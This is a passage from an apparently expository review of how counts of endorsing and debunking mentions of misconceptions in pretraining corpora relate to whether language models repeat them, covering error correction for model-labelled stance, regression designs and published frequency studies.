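true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, an observed share of 30% becomes (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 25%. An observed 5% becomes −6%, which is impossible. Even if nobody endorsed the myth, the model would mislabel about 10% of the debunking passages as endorsements, so an observed 5% can't be distinguished from zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct a model's judgments of whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and set such negative results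 to zero. In a large sample, though, an observed share well below 10% also suggests that specificity for this myth is better than 0.9, and the researcher should measure it again.

Errors of this kind also make the shares for different myths look closer together than they are. With both rates at 0.9, a true share of 10% appears as 18%, and a true share of 90% appears as 82%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncorrected shares are generally too high when the true share is low and too low when it is high.

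Estimating sensitivity and specificity from passages that people have also labelled adds uncertainty. Suppose the model labels 30% of 1,000 passages as endorsing, and people have checked its labels on 100 endorsing and 100 debunking passages. Using the variance formula from Lee and colleagues (without its small-sample adjustments), the corrected share is 25% with a margin of 7 points. If the model labelled a million passages instead, the margin would still be about 6 points, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 checked by hand. For a myth that most writers debunk, it is better to hand-label mainly debunking passages, because they are used to estimate specificity. In this example, uncertainty about specificity contributes nine times as much to the variance as uncertainty about sensitivity.

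Estimating the error rates once and applying them to every myth can put the myths in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the same shortcut when one model grades the answers of two others. On a set of biology questions, the grader was much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the grader's error rates for just one of them led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

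The same could happen with two myths. Suppose the true endorsing share is 35% for A and 30% for B, and the labelling model's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. A's debunkers write plainly, so specificity is 0.95. B's debunkers often put the myth in their headlines, so specificity is 0.75. The observed shares will be 35% for A and 45% for B. Correcting both with the average specificity of 0.85 gives 26% and 39%, which makes the comparison worse, because B now appears 13 points higher than A instead of 10, when its true share is 5 points lower. Each myth needs some hand-labelled passages of its own.

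### Four competing predictors

With separate counts, a researcher can test several ideas about what makes a model endorse a misconception.

If familiarity drives endorsement, the total number of mentions should predict it, because a debunking would strengthen the myth about as much as a sincere assertion does. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) reports an exploratory analysis consistent with this, in which models were less likely to classify a statement as false the more frequent it was. But the researchers elicited the frequencies instead of counting mentions in a training corpus, and they didn't separate endorsing from debunking text.

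A second possibility is that only endorsing mentions matter, because the model learns to ignore claims presented as false. Alternatively, debunking mentions may teach the model that the claim is false. The best predictor would then be the share of mentions that endorse the claim, and the model would be as likely to repeat a myth with 100 endorsing mentions and 10 debunking ones as a myth with 10,000 and 1,000.

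The last comparison is between endorsing mentions and statements of the correct answer. A neurology textbook may explain that people use all of their brain without mentioning the myth. Such text doesn't enter the endorsing share, but it competes with the myth when a model answers a question. This comparison is therefore the closest to frequency matching as a claim about competing answers. Finding these statements takes a separate search, and for some misconceptions they hardly exist, because few people write that sugar doesn't affect how active children are unless they have heard that it does.

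### A regression that compares them

A logistic regression can estimate the effect of each count while holding the others constant. For each myth, let E be the number of endorsing mentions, D the number of debunking mentions, and C the number of statements of the correct answer that don't mention the myth. Let p be the probability that the model endorses the myth. The regression is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ log E + b₂ log D + b₃ log C.

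If any count is zero, the researcher can add 1 to all of them before taking logarithms. The coefficients show how the odds of endorsement change with each count. For example, if b₁ is 0.5, a myth with four times as many endorsing mentions has twice the odds of endorsement, other things being equal. Each hypothesis implies a different pattern of signs for the coefficients.

| What predicts endorsement | b₁ (endorsing) | b₂ (debunking) | b₃ (correct answer) |
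|---|---|---|---|
| Total mentions | Positive | Positive | Zero |
| Endorsing mentions | Positive | Zero | Zero |
| Endorsing share | Positive | Negative, same size as b₁ | Zero |
| Endorsing mentions against correct answers | Positive | Near zero | Negative, same size as b₁ |

The sign of b₂ is the most informative result because it shows whether debunking text is associated with more endorsement or less. The pattern for total mentions is approximate, since the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms, so it is worth fitting a separate regression on the logarithm of the total and comparing how well the two regressions predict endorsement.

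Frequency matching predicts specific coefficients. If the model endorsed each myth with probability E / (E + D), the myth's endorsing share, the odds would be E / D and the log odds would be log E − log D. The regression should then give b₁ = 1, b₂ = −1 and b₀ = 0. If the competing mentions of the correct answer are those in C, the same argument gives b₁ = 1 and b₃ = −1.

This prediction applies to the model's probabilities and not necessarily to the answers it generates. A program that always picks the most probable answer would repeat every myth with a share above 50% and none below it, even if the model's probabilities matched the shares perfectly. The regression would then give coefficients much larger than 1. When the probabilities are available, an ordinary linear regression is better, with the logarithm of the ratio of the misconception's probability to the correct answer's as the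 outcome. This outcome also distinguishes a model that gives the myth slightly more probability than the correct answer from one that gives it nearly all the probability.

Ceron and colleagues carried out a simpler version of this design for political opinions. They sampled about 470,000 documents from Dolma 3, plus documents from other corpora, and had GPT-5.4 mini label whether each one supported or opposed eight policies. They scored each policy as (S − O) / (S + O), where S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents. This is the endorsing share on a scale from −1 to 1. To measure the models' own stances, they asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements, sampling 30 answers to each of 72 versions of every statement.

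The correlation between the stances in Dolma 3 and those of the Olmo 3 base model was 0.92 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.99), and the average across all pairs of model and dataset in the study was 0.88. This is encouraging for the endorsing share as a predictor, but the researchers didn't compare it with the number of supporting documents or the total. The pretraining corpora were also so similar in stance, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model's answers would probably have matched another model's corpus nearly as well. Nothing in the study corresponds to C, because policy questions have no correct answer.

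### Why the effects are hard to separate

Famous myths attract both believers and debunkers, so endorsing mentions (E) and debunking mentions (D) tend to rise together. In the following invented dataset, the model repeats any myth with at least 2,000 endorsing mentions, however many debunking mentions there are.

| Myth (invented) | Endorsing | Debunking | Total | Endorsing share | Does the model repeat it? |
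|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 | 40% | Yes |
| B | 12,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 | 60% | Yes |
| C | 6,000 | 9,000 | 15,000 | 40% | Yes |
| D | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 60% | Yes |
| E | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 40% | No |
| F | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% | No |
| G | 200 | 300 | 500 | 40% | No |
| H | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% | No |

A researcher who didn't know the rule could eliminate the endorsing share, because it averages 50% for both the myths the model repeats and those it rejects. But the other three columns predict the answers perfectly. The model repeats every myth with at least 2,000 debunking mentions and none with 1,500 or fewer, so debunking a myth appears to make models repeat it.

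The logarithms of E and D have a correlation of 0.98 here. In a linear regression, that makes the standard error of each coefficient about five times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, and offsetting the increase would take roughly 30 times as many myths.

Adding myths whose endorsing and debunking counts differ sharply is far more efficient. Suppose the researcher finds two more, each with 8,400 mentions. Myth I has 8,000 endorsing and 400 debunking mentions, and myth J has 400 endorsing and 8,000 debunking. The model repeats I and rejects J. The total can't explain this, since it is the same for both, and the debunking count predicts the opposite. Adding both myths to the dataset lowers the correlation to 0.76.

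A good sample therefore includes myths with mismatched endorsing and debunking counts. Advertising claims that fact-checkers have ignored might resemble myth I, and rumours that became famous mainly through their debunking might resemble myth J. Choosing myths by their counts is safe as long as the researcher hasn't looked at the model's answers.

Labelling errors distort the counts most for myths like J. With the GPT-4 error rates that Gligorić and colleagues measured, the labels would show about 2,260 endorsing mentions of J instead of 400, and more than four-fifths of those would be debunking mentions. J would appear to have enough endorsing mentions for the model to repeat it, so the model's rejection of J would wrongly count against the true rule.

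Random errors in the counts cause a different problem, which Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) illustrate in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* with simulated data on ice cream sales and drownings in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and the relationship between them disappears once a regression accounts for recorded temperature. But when the researchers replaced the temperature with people's rough ratings of how hot it felt, ice cream sales still appeared to predict drownings in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Adjusting for the ratings removed only part of the effect of heat, and the regression attributed the rest to ice cream sales.

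Even if only endorsing mentions affect the model, debunking mentions could appear to matter when the estimates of E are noisy. D would then partly stand in for the true value of E, making b₂ positive, which would look like evidence for the total-mentions hypothesis. A larger sample makes this worse because it detects the spurious effect more reliably. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 300 observations and fairly accurate measurements, the false-positive rate was 9% instead of the intended 5%. In another, with 3,000 observations and poor measurements, it was 48%, even though the underlying correlations were weaker.

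Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives were most common when measurements were moderately reliable, which would mean that slightly better labels could produce more of them. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, however, attributes this pattern to an artifact. Either way, the remedy is to measure the noise and include it in the analysis. A researcher can split each myth's labelled passages into two random halves, calculate the counts from each half, and check how closely the two sets of counts agree. Structural equation models, which Westfall and Yarkoni recommend, can use the level of agreement to estimate the effects of the true counts.

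### Item difficulty and topic

A model would judge some false claims to be true even if it had never read them, because they sound right. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models track what is true or what sounds true. The researchers gave models examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. During pretraining, the models switched repeatedly between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true.

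Plausibility can therefore make counts and answers correlate even if models don't learn from repetition. People are presumably more likely to repeat a claim that sounds right, and a model is more likely to accept it, so E and endorsement would rise together. A researcher can ask people to rate each claim's plausibility and add the ratings to the regression. This works poorly for famous myths, because most raters will have heard them already, and repetition makes claims seem truer to people.

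A model might also prefer "10%" to "100%" after any question about percentages. One check is to replace "brain" with "liver" in the question, much as TruthfulQA made its control questions by changing a few words. If the model still says "10%", its answer about the brain is weak evidence that it learned the myth.

Topics differ in both their mention counts and how models answer questions about them. Health myths attract more professional debunkers than history myths, and a model may also have learned to be more careful about health. If a study pooled the two, D could appear to reduce endorsement even if it had no effect within either topic. With a separate intercept for each topic, the regression compares health myths with other health myths. Unmeasured differences between myths can remain, so the strongest evidence of causation comes from retraining models on altered text, as Tian and Rizoiu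 did in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026).

### How many myths, and a test on new ones

The number of myths limits these studies more than the number of passages does. Ceron and colleagues had eight policies, and Jia and colleagues had 12 claims. With 12 claims, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.75, which is compatible with no relationship or a strong one.

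A common rule for logistic regression is to have ten events per coefficient, where events are the cases in the smaller of the two outcome groups. The regression above has three coefficients besides the intercept, so it would need 30 events, or 150 myths if a model endorses 20% of them. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) found little support for the number ten, since only one of three earlier simulation studies backed it. But small samples do exaggerate effects. In the paper's simulations with six to ten events per coefficient, the estimates were too large by 8% on average, and by 31% in the worst case. Firth's correction, which penalizes extreme estimates, reduced the average error to 0.4%. None of this accounts for noisy counts, and closely correlated counts would require many more myths.

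Small datasets can also make the ordinary method fail. In the invented table, every myth with at least 3,000 endorsing mentions gets a "yes" and every other myth gets a "no". Statisticians call this separation. The steeper the curve, the better it fits, so the estimate of b₁ grows without limit. Firth's correction gives a finite estimate. *Bring More Data!* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019) discusses the alternative of collecting more cases until the separation goes away. For misconceptions, extra cases are useful mainly if their endorsing and debunking counts are mismatched, and Firth's correction can't distinguish the effects of E and D if the two always rise and fall together.

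Finally, researchers should test each regression on myths they did not use to fit it. Adding a predictor never worsens the fit to the original data, so a regression with three counts will look at least as good as one with E alone, whether or not D and C matter. With 150 myths, a researcher could fit each competing regression on 120, use it to predict the model's answers on the other 30, and repeat this until every myth has been held out once. A suitable score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the regression assigned to what the model did, with lower scores being better. If the model repeats a myth, a regression that gave this an 80% probability scores 0.22, while one that gave it 20% scores 1.61.

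It is better to hold out whole topics than individual myths. The 10% myth and the claim that people are "left-brained" or "right-brained" appear in many of the same articles, so a regression fitted on one has an unfair advantage in predicting the other. The scores also need a baseline, such as a regression that uses only the plausibility ratings, to show whether frequency improves predictions for held-out topics. Each held-out group should include some myths like I and J, because the total and endorsing counts will lead to the same prediction for most of the others.

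## How corpus frequency predicts what models know about true facts

Most studies that compare frequency in training data with model answers concern true facts. Some also include cases where a wrong answer is more common than the right one, and these cases are the closest to misconceptions.

### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues gave arithmetic questions to GPT-J and two smaller GPT-Neo models (*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, 2022). They also counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the models' pretraining corpus. Overall, GPT-J was more accurate with the more common numbers. Its accuracy with 23 and with 24 differed by more than 20 percentage points, although a model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with either.

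The researchers measured this with a "performance gap", which is the average accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers minus the average on the least frequent tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 points. On addition it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points. With 16 examples it converted decades to years perfectly, so accuracy could not vary with frequency and the gap was zero.

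Even the "rare" numbers in this study appear millions of times in the Pile, so frequency effects aren't confined to obscure terms. But a number's frequency doesn't measure how often facts about it appear. The Pile may contain the number 23 millions of times but hardly ever contain the fact that 23 times 18 is 414. When Razeghi and colleagues counted how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer, the gap for multiplication grew to 89.9 points.

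They make no causal claim, and an alternative explanation is that round numbers such as 10 and 20 are probably both common in text and easy to multiply.

### Counting documents that contain the question and the answer

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) studies facts rather than numbers. For each question, a program counts the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the answer. If the question is which city the poet Dante was born in, this co-occurrence count is the number of documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The program first links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, so "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. If a question contains several entities, the program uses the one that appears most often with the answer.

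The researchers applied this to trivia questions and to models with public training data. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when 10 documents contained both entities and more than 55% when 10,000 did, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. The pattern also held for the GPT-Neo models and for a second set of questions, which people had typed into Google.

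The counts were fairly rough. Kandpal and colleagues took 300 questions, read one document counted as relevant to each, and found that 33% of the documents had enough information to answer the question. Another 27% had some relevant information, which gives the method a precision of about 60%. The other 40% mentioned both entities but had no relevant information.

Random errors of this kind would usually weaken a correlation. A more serious problem is that famous entities may appear together by chance more often, so the count would partly measure fame. To check this, the researchers tried counting only the question entity or only the answer entity. Both counts correlated with accuracy across all the questions, but neither did among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents. Training on many documents about Dante and many about Florence was apparently not enough without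 text connecting the two.

*NanoKnow* (2026) reports a similar result with cleaner counts, because it used a language model to check that each document really contained the answer. Nanochat, a small open model, was more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 verified documents as on those with one to five.

Counts of single names were much worse predictors in *MemoReason* (2026), which tested a version of Olmo 3 tuned to reason before it answers. The researchers replaced the names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and measured how much the model's accuracy on questions about each document fell. If familiarity with the real names had helped, accuracy should have fallen more for documents with more common names. The correlation between the names' average frequency and the drop was −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03. The researchers don't take this to rule out an effect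 of exposure, and averaging over all the names in a document may have hidden one. Still, the result is another reason to ignore how often the corpus mentions brains in general when predicting whether a model will repeat the 10% myth.

### Whether frequency causes the knowledge

Kandpal and colleagues found that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. They measured human accuracy on questions that five people had answered, scoring one person's answers against the other four's. The result suggests that models don't do worse on rare questions just because those questions are harder.

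This comparison is less convincing than it sounds, because the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them and the models answered from memory. A better comparison comes from another experiment in the same paper, which gave GPT-Neo models the paragraph containing the answer. Their accuracy then fell slightly as the number of relevant documents rose, as it did for people. So the models could answer questions about rare facts when they had the text, and they probably struggled without it because they had not memorized the answers.

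The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained another on a copy of C4 with some documents deleted. They sampled 100 trivia questions at each level of frequency and deleted every document that mentioned both the question entity and the answer entity for any of those questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, since neither did well on them.

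The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, and the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30%, would have shown how much of the drop came from this general weakening. Weakening seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the drop was largest on the questions with the most deleted documents. The experiment is good evidence that the documents matter, but it compares having all of them with having none, so it doesn't show what would happen to a model trained on half as many.

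How often a fact appears in training data is likely to affect whether a model knows it, because of the way models learn. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that a fact's expected contribution to each training update is proportional to how often it appears, and that later updates for other text can overwrite what the model learned from a rare fact.

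Earlier exposure may also affect what a model learns later. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of several models on new documents. An entity's frequency was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned or kept updated facts about it. Even for common entities, accuracy rose during the first few passes through the documents and then declined.

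Kandpal and colleagues also found that their counts correlate strongly across corpora. For the same trivia questions, the rank correlations between counts in the Pile, C4 and ROOTS (BLOOM's corpus) were between 0.95 and 0.97. Wikipedia's correlations with the web corpora were between 0.87 and 0.91. This supports using a public corpus as a substitute for closed training data, at least for counts that ignore what the documents say about the two entities.

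### When a wrong answer is more common

Facts whose wrong answer appears more often than the right one are a closer parallel to misconceptions. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, had GPT-J and the GPT-Neo models complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". They counted how many documents in the Pile contained both the subject and each possible answer.

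One simple rule is to take the answers that are correct for some sentence of the same type and choose the one that appears with the subject in the most documents. This rule gave the right answer about 60% of the time, and GPT-J did no better. Both can fail when the true answer is not the most common one, as in these examples.

| Sentence to complete | Correct answer (shared documents) | GPT-J's answer (shared documents) |
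|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| *La Promesse* was created in | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |

A false answer that matches the corpus statistics is not always a repeated misconception. Few people have probably claimed that Google owns Bell Labs, but the two names appear together for other reasons, and GPT-J may have learned the association from text that doesn't contain the mistake.

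Overall, in 38% of its failures, GPT-J gave a word with a higher co-occurrence count than the correct answer. The share was 15% when the correct answer appeared in about 72% of the documents mentioning the subject, and 95% when it appeared in about 1% of them.

Some of that increase is automatic, because when the correct answer almost never appears with the subject, most wrong answers will have higher counts, even ones chosen at random. Kang and Choi don't report how often a random wrong answer would have a higher count than the correct one. Still, GPT-J's wrong answers in the rarest group appeared in an average of 26% of the documents that mention the subject, which seems too high for random choices.

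In the remaining 62% of failures, GPT-J gave a wrong answer that was no more common than the right one, so a preference for the most frequent answer can't explain them. Larger models and further training on facts raised accuracy, but the correlation with co-occurrence remained in both cases.

Correct answers tend to have high counts, so it is hard to tell whether a model relies on the counts or has learned the fact. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to separate the two without retraining the model. They studied BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks in sentences. For each subject, they compared the two answers that co-occurred with it most often, using the same test sentence and adjusting for the size of the counts. Being the most common answer raised the chance that BERT would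 choose it by an estimated 18.5 percentage points for the smaller version and 19.8 for the larger. Seeing the exact test sentence in training raised the chance that BERT would complete it the same way by only 3.0 and 4.1 points.

These estimates are reliable only if the researchers included everything that affects both the counts and the answers, which nobody can fully test. But the test sentences were useful because many of them changed the meaning while keeping the same type of answer, with wordings such as "is not located in" or "is mistakenly believed to be in". In one example, the model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". It seems to have relied on the association between the two names despite the "not".

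This is only indirect evidence that debunking text can strengthen a myth, because the "not" was in the test sentence. A model could ignore a negation there and still have learned from the negations in its training text. BERT is also weak by current standards.

Recent models make errors that look similar. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi but add that the person did not formulate special relativity. A model that follows the association between special relativity and Einstein will choose the wrong man. Recent models from four companies had error rates between 2.5% and 37.2% on 2,925 such questions. In many of the errors, the model gave the right answer when asked about the decisive fact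 separately.

Hu and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Roughly, the model produces the more frequent association if the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. The theorem depends heavily on that assumption, yet the added fact is there precisely to change their plausibility. Hu and colleagues also did not count the training data frequencies their argument relies on, so the error rates are consistent with the theory but only weakly test it.

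### How the effect changes during training

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed models through training to see when frequency matters. They asked the models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. OLMo 2's pretraining corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, so a model that chose the more common name would wrongly answer France. Choosing the more common name is still a reasonable guess in general, because larger countries tend to have more mentions.

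The researchers used a regression to predict each model's choices from which name was more common so far in training, which came first in the question, and which was correct. They then measured how much worse the predictions became without each of these factors. In small models trained for the study, frequency was the best predictor at first. Later, the models tended to choose the name in a particular position, such as the first. With enough examples of the task in the training data, they eventually learned the correct comparison.

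OLMo 2 went through similar phases. At the earliest public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor of its answers on 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong, so the model was not just using partial knowledge of the right answer. The 13-billion and 32-billion versions eventually learned to compare countries by area, but the two smaller ones never did.

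Chan and colleagues tested whether the data caused the early phase by training small models on text selected to mention every country about equally often. The phase became much weaker, but this selection also changed the text's subject matter, which may have had its own effect.

Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the correct country was the more common one. This is probably the most relevant finding for misconceptions, because the relative frequency of two competing answers mattered even though both were common. But a model can work out which country is larger if it has learned their areas. It can't similarly calculate the share of the brain that people use, so it may have less opportunity to stop giving the more common answer.

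### How much frequency explains

A clear average trend can leave most of the variation between individual questions unexplained. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, measured how closely a model's probabilities follow the corpus. They matched phrases in each question with related phrases in its answer and calculated

corpus probability = documents containing both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase.

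They then calculated the rank correlation between these probabilities and the model's probabilities for the same answer phrases, which they call "distributional memorization". Their main models were Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile.

| Task | Correlation with corpus probabilities | As models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Above 0.35 at its highest | Rises |
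| Exam questions that mainly need knowledge | Above 0.25 at its highest | Falls |
| Translation | Not significant | More new phrase pairs |
| School mathematics problems | Not significant | Rankings diverge further from the corpus |

Even for trivia, the rank correlation is only 0.35, so one ranking accounts for about 12% of the variance in the other. Strict frequency matching would give a correlation close to 1. Some of the shortfall must come from noise in the corpus probabilities, which are calculated without regard to what the documents say, but the noise would have to be large to lower a perfect correlation to 0.35.

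Models translated better from languages with more related phrase pairs in the corpus, but their probabilities didn't track how often particular phrases appeared. The extra text seems to have helped them learn the language in general. The mathematics result is weaker evidence because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems.

Questions about misconceptions are presumably more like trivia than like translation or mathematics. A model needs to recall the answer to "What percentage of the brain do humans use?" For other questions, such as whether a coin is due to land heads after five tails, a model can also work out the answer by reasoning, so frequency may predict those answers less well.

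### Equivalent facts and popularity in OLMo

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the co-occurrence count can't predict the answer. The researchers asked OLMo 2 about relationships that hold in both directions, such as marriage. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, and the same documents mention both people, so the count is the same in either order. They asked each question in both orders and counted how often the 32-billion-parameter model answered yes. The table shows the results for couples in which one spouse had at least 100,000 mentions.

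| Mentions of the lesser-known spouse | Famous spouse named first | Lesser-known spouse named first |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |

When both spouses had more than 100,000 mentions, the order made no significant difference. The results for siblings and twinned towns were similar, but for places that border each other the effect was small or absent. The researchers suggest that writers usually make the famous person the subject of the sentence, so the fact mostly appears in that order in the training data.

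All the statements in the study were true, so a model that was more likely to answer yes when a question began with a famous name would have produced the same pattern. The counts came from Dolma 1.7, which makes up only part of OLMo 2's training data, but that is unlikely to matter much when the two groups of names differ in frequency by a factor of 100 or more.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) made more complete counts in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They used infini-gram to index all 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training data and counted the mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, works of art and products. They then asked the models which of two entities was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking, but did not test factual knowledge.

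The table gives the average rank correlations with the training counts, for the 32-billion-parameter model and for views of the entities' Wikipedia pages.

| Entities | Model's popularity ranking | Wikipedia page views |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.795 | 0.755 |
| The 1,000 least mentioned | 0.308 | 0.101 |
| The 1,000 most mentioned | 0.509 | 0.408 |

Much of the 0.795 comes from how the researchers chose the entities. For each type, they took only the 200 entities with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most from a larger sample. The difference between two equal groups like these accounts for three-quarters of the variance in the ranks. A model that could tell the famous entities from the obscure ones, but ranked them at random within each group, would therefore score 0.75.

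The correlations within the groups are more informative. They show that the model's estimates of popularity follow its training data to some extent, and more closely than page views do. They also show how much weaker a correlation can be when the entities are all rare or all well known.

### Applying co-occurrence counts to misconceptions

Co-occurrence counts ignore stance, so they treat a debunking document like an endorsing one. Comparing the count for the myth with the count for the correct answer doesn't solve this problem. Suppose every debunking document states both answers, for example by saying that people use 100% of the brain and not 10%. With E for endorsing documents, D for debunking ones and C for those that give only the correct answer, as in the regression above,

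documents containing the myth's answer = E + D

documents containing the correct answer = C + D.

The debunking documents add the same amount to both counts, so however many there are, the myth's answer is more common whenever E is greater than C. Here are two invented myths.

| Myth | Endorsing (E) | Debunking (D) | Correct answer only (C) | Myth's count | Correct answer's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
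| K | 900 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 150 |
| L | 100 | 900 | 50 | 1,000 | 950 |

A model that followed Kang and Choi's simple rule would repeat both myths, even though the endorsing share of L is only 10%. In practice, many debunkers reject the 10% figure without giving a correct one, which would favour the myth even more under this rule.

Frequency evidence is also harder to apply to famous myths, because the strongest of it comes from questions with between 10 and 10,000 relevant documents, where a model may not have learned the answer at all. A famous myth could easily have 50,000 mentions. At BLOOM's rate of improvement, doubling that number would make a model only about 3 percentage points more likely to know that the claim exists, and probably less, since accuracy can't rise forever. Knowing that a claim exists also doesn't mean accepting it, since a model needs to have read about the 10%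 myth either to repeat it or to call it a myth.

A study limited to famous myths might therefore find almost no correlation between a myth's total mentions and how often models endorse it. Mozafari and colleagues' results suggest that this would happen partly because famous myths are too similar in frequency. Including obscure misconceptions would widen the range, but would also add cases in which the model never learned the claim and makes up an answer.

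For well-known myths, the relative frequency of the competing answers is a more promising predictor than total frequency. Nearly all the country names that Chan and colleagues studied are common, yet which of the two names was more common still affected the models' accuracy. Similarly, a myth can be mentioned often while the correct answer is either much more common or rarely written down.

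## Misconception counts compared with model answers

To test whether relative frequency matters, researchers need to count how many texts endorse each misconception and how many debunk it, then question a model trained on those texts. The closest published example is Jia and colleagues' work on disputed medical claims.

### Twelve medical claims

The researchers chose twelve pairs of terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism", each standing for a disputed or debunked claim. They estimated how many documents in Dolma, C4 and RedPajama endorse each claim by having GPT-4o label a sample of up to 100 documents per claim, as described earlier. They then questioned a model built on each corpus: OLMo Instruct for Dolma, Google's Flan T5 for C4, and Alpaca, a tuned version of Meta's first LLaMA model, for RedPajama. They also tested Llama 3.1 Instruct, whose training data is private, and several medical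 models, but no base models.

For each claim, the paper estimates the number of endorsing documents and gives a "supporting ratio", the share of documents that endorse the claim. The ratio excludes unclear documents, while the estimate includes them in its denominator. This matters because a substantial fraction of the documents were unclear. Most of those were low-quality pages, such as long lists of terms, and many were near-copies of one another.

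Dividing the number by the ratio therefore gives the documents that take a side, and not all the documents that mention the claim. For vaccines and autism in Dolma, 46,000 / 0.31 is about 148,000 documents, of which about 102,000 debunk the claim. The same scaling applies to both labels, so for any claim

debunking documents = endorsing documents × (1 − share) / share.

The paper doesn't report how many labels were unclear, so the total number of mentions cannot be recovered. The table shows the Dolma figures, and those for debunking documents were derived from this formula.

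| Terms in the claim | Endorsing documents | Endorsing share | Debunking documents (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, autism | 46,000 | 31% | 100,000 |
| Ivermectin, COVID-19 | 27,000 | 30% | 63,000 |
| Gerson therapy (a juice-based diet), cancer | 7,200 | 52% | 6,600 |
| 5G, COVID-19 | 7,000 | 13% | 47,000 |
| Fluoride, cancer | 5,000 | 61% | 3,200 |
| Antiperspirant, breast cancer | 1,800 | 43% | 2,400 |
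| Chelation (removal of heavy metals), autism | 990 | 23% | 3,300 |
| Chelation, cancer | 780 | 20% | 3,100 |
| Masks, oxygenation | 390 | 29% | 950 |
| Magnet therapy, arthritis | 330 | 66% | 170 |
| Vaccines, microchips | 330 | 4% | 7,900 |
| MMS (a bleach solution), autism | 120 | 6% | 1,900 |

Endorsing document counts and endorsing shares give different predictions about which claims a model will repeat. The vaccines and autism claim has by far the most endorsing documents but ranks fifth by endorsing share. Magnet therapy for arthritis has the highest share but is tied for tenth by endorsing documents. Across all twelve claims, the rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.37. The logarithms of the endorsing and debunking counts are also less correlated here (about 0.80) than in the invented example of myths A to H (0.98).

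Small differences in share are unreliable because each claim has at most 100 labelled documents. A share of 30% or 60% has a margin of error of at least 9 percentage points, so the difference between magnet therapy and fluoride could be due to chance. The paper also doesn't report checking GPT-4o's stance labels against human labels, and labelling errors would have the largest effect on the most heavily debunked claims.

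The shares are reasonably consistent between corpora. The rank correlation between Dolma and RedPajama is 0.88 for the shares and 0.86 for the endorsing counts. This is a fairly easy test because the two corpora contain much of the same web text, but it suggests that a substitute corpus can be about as useful for shares as for counts.

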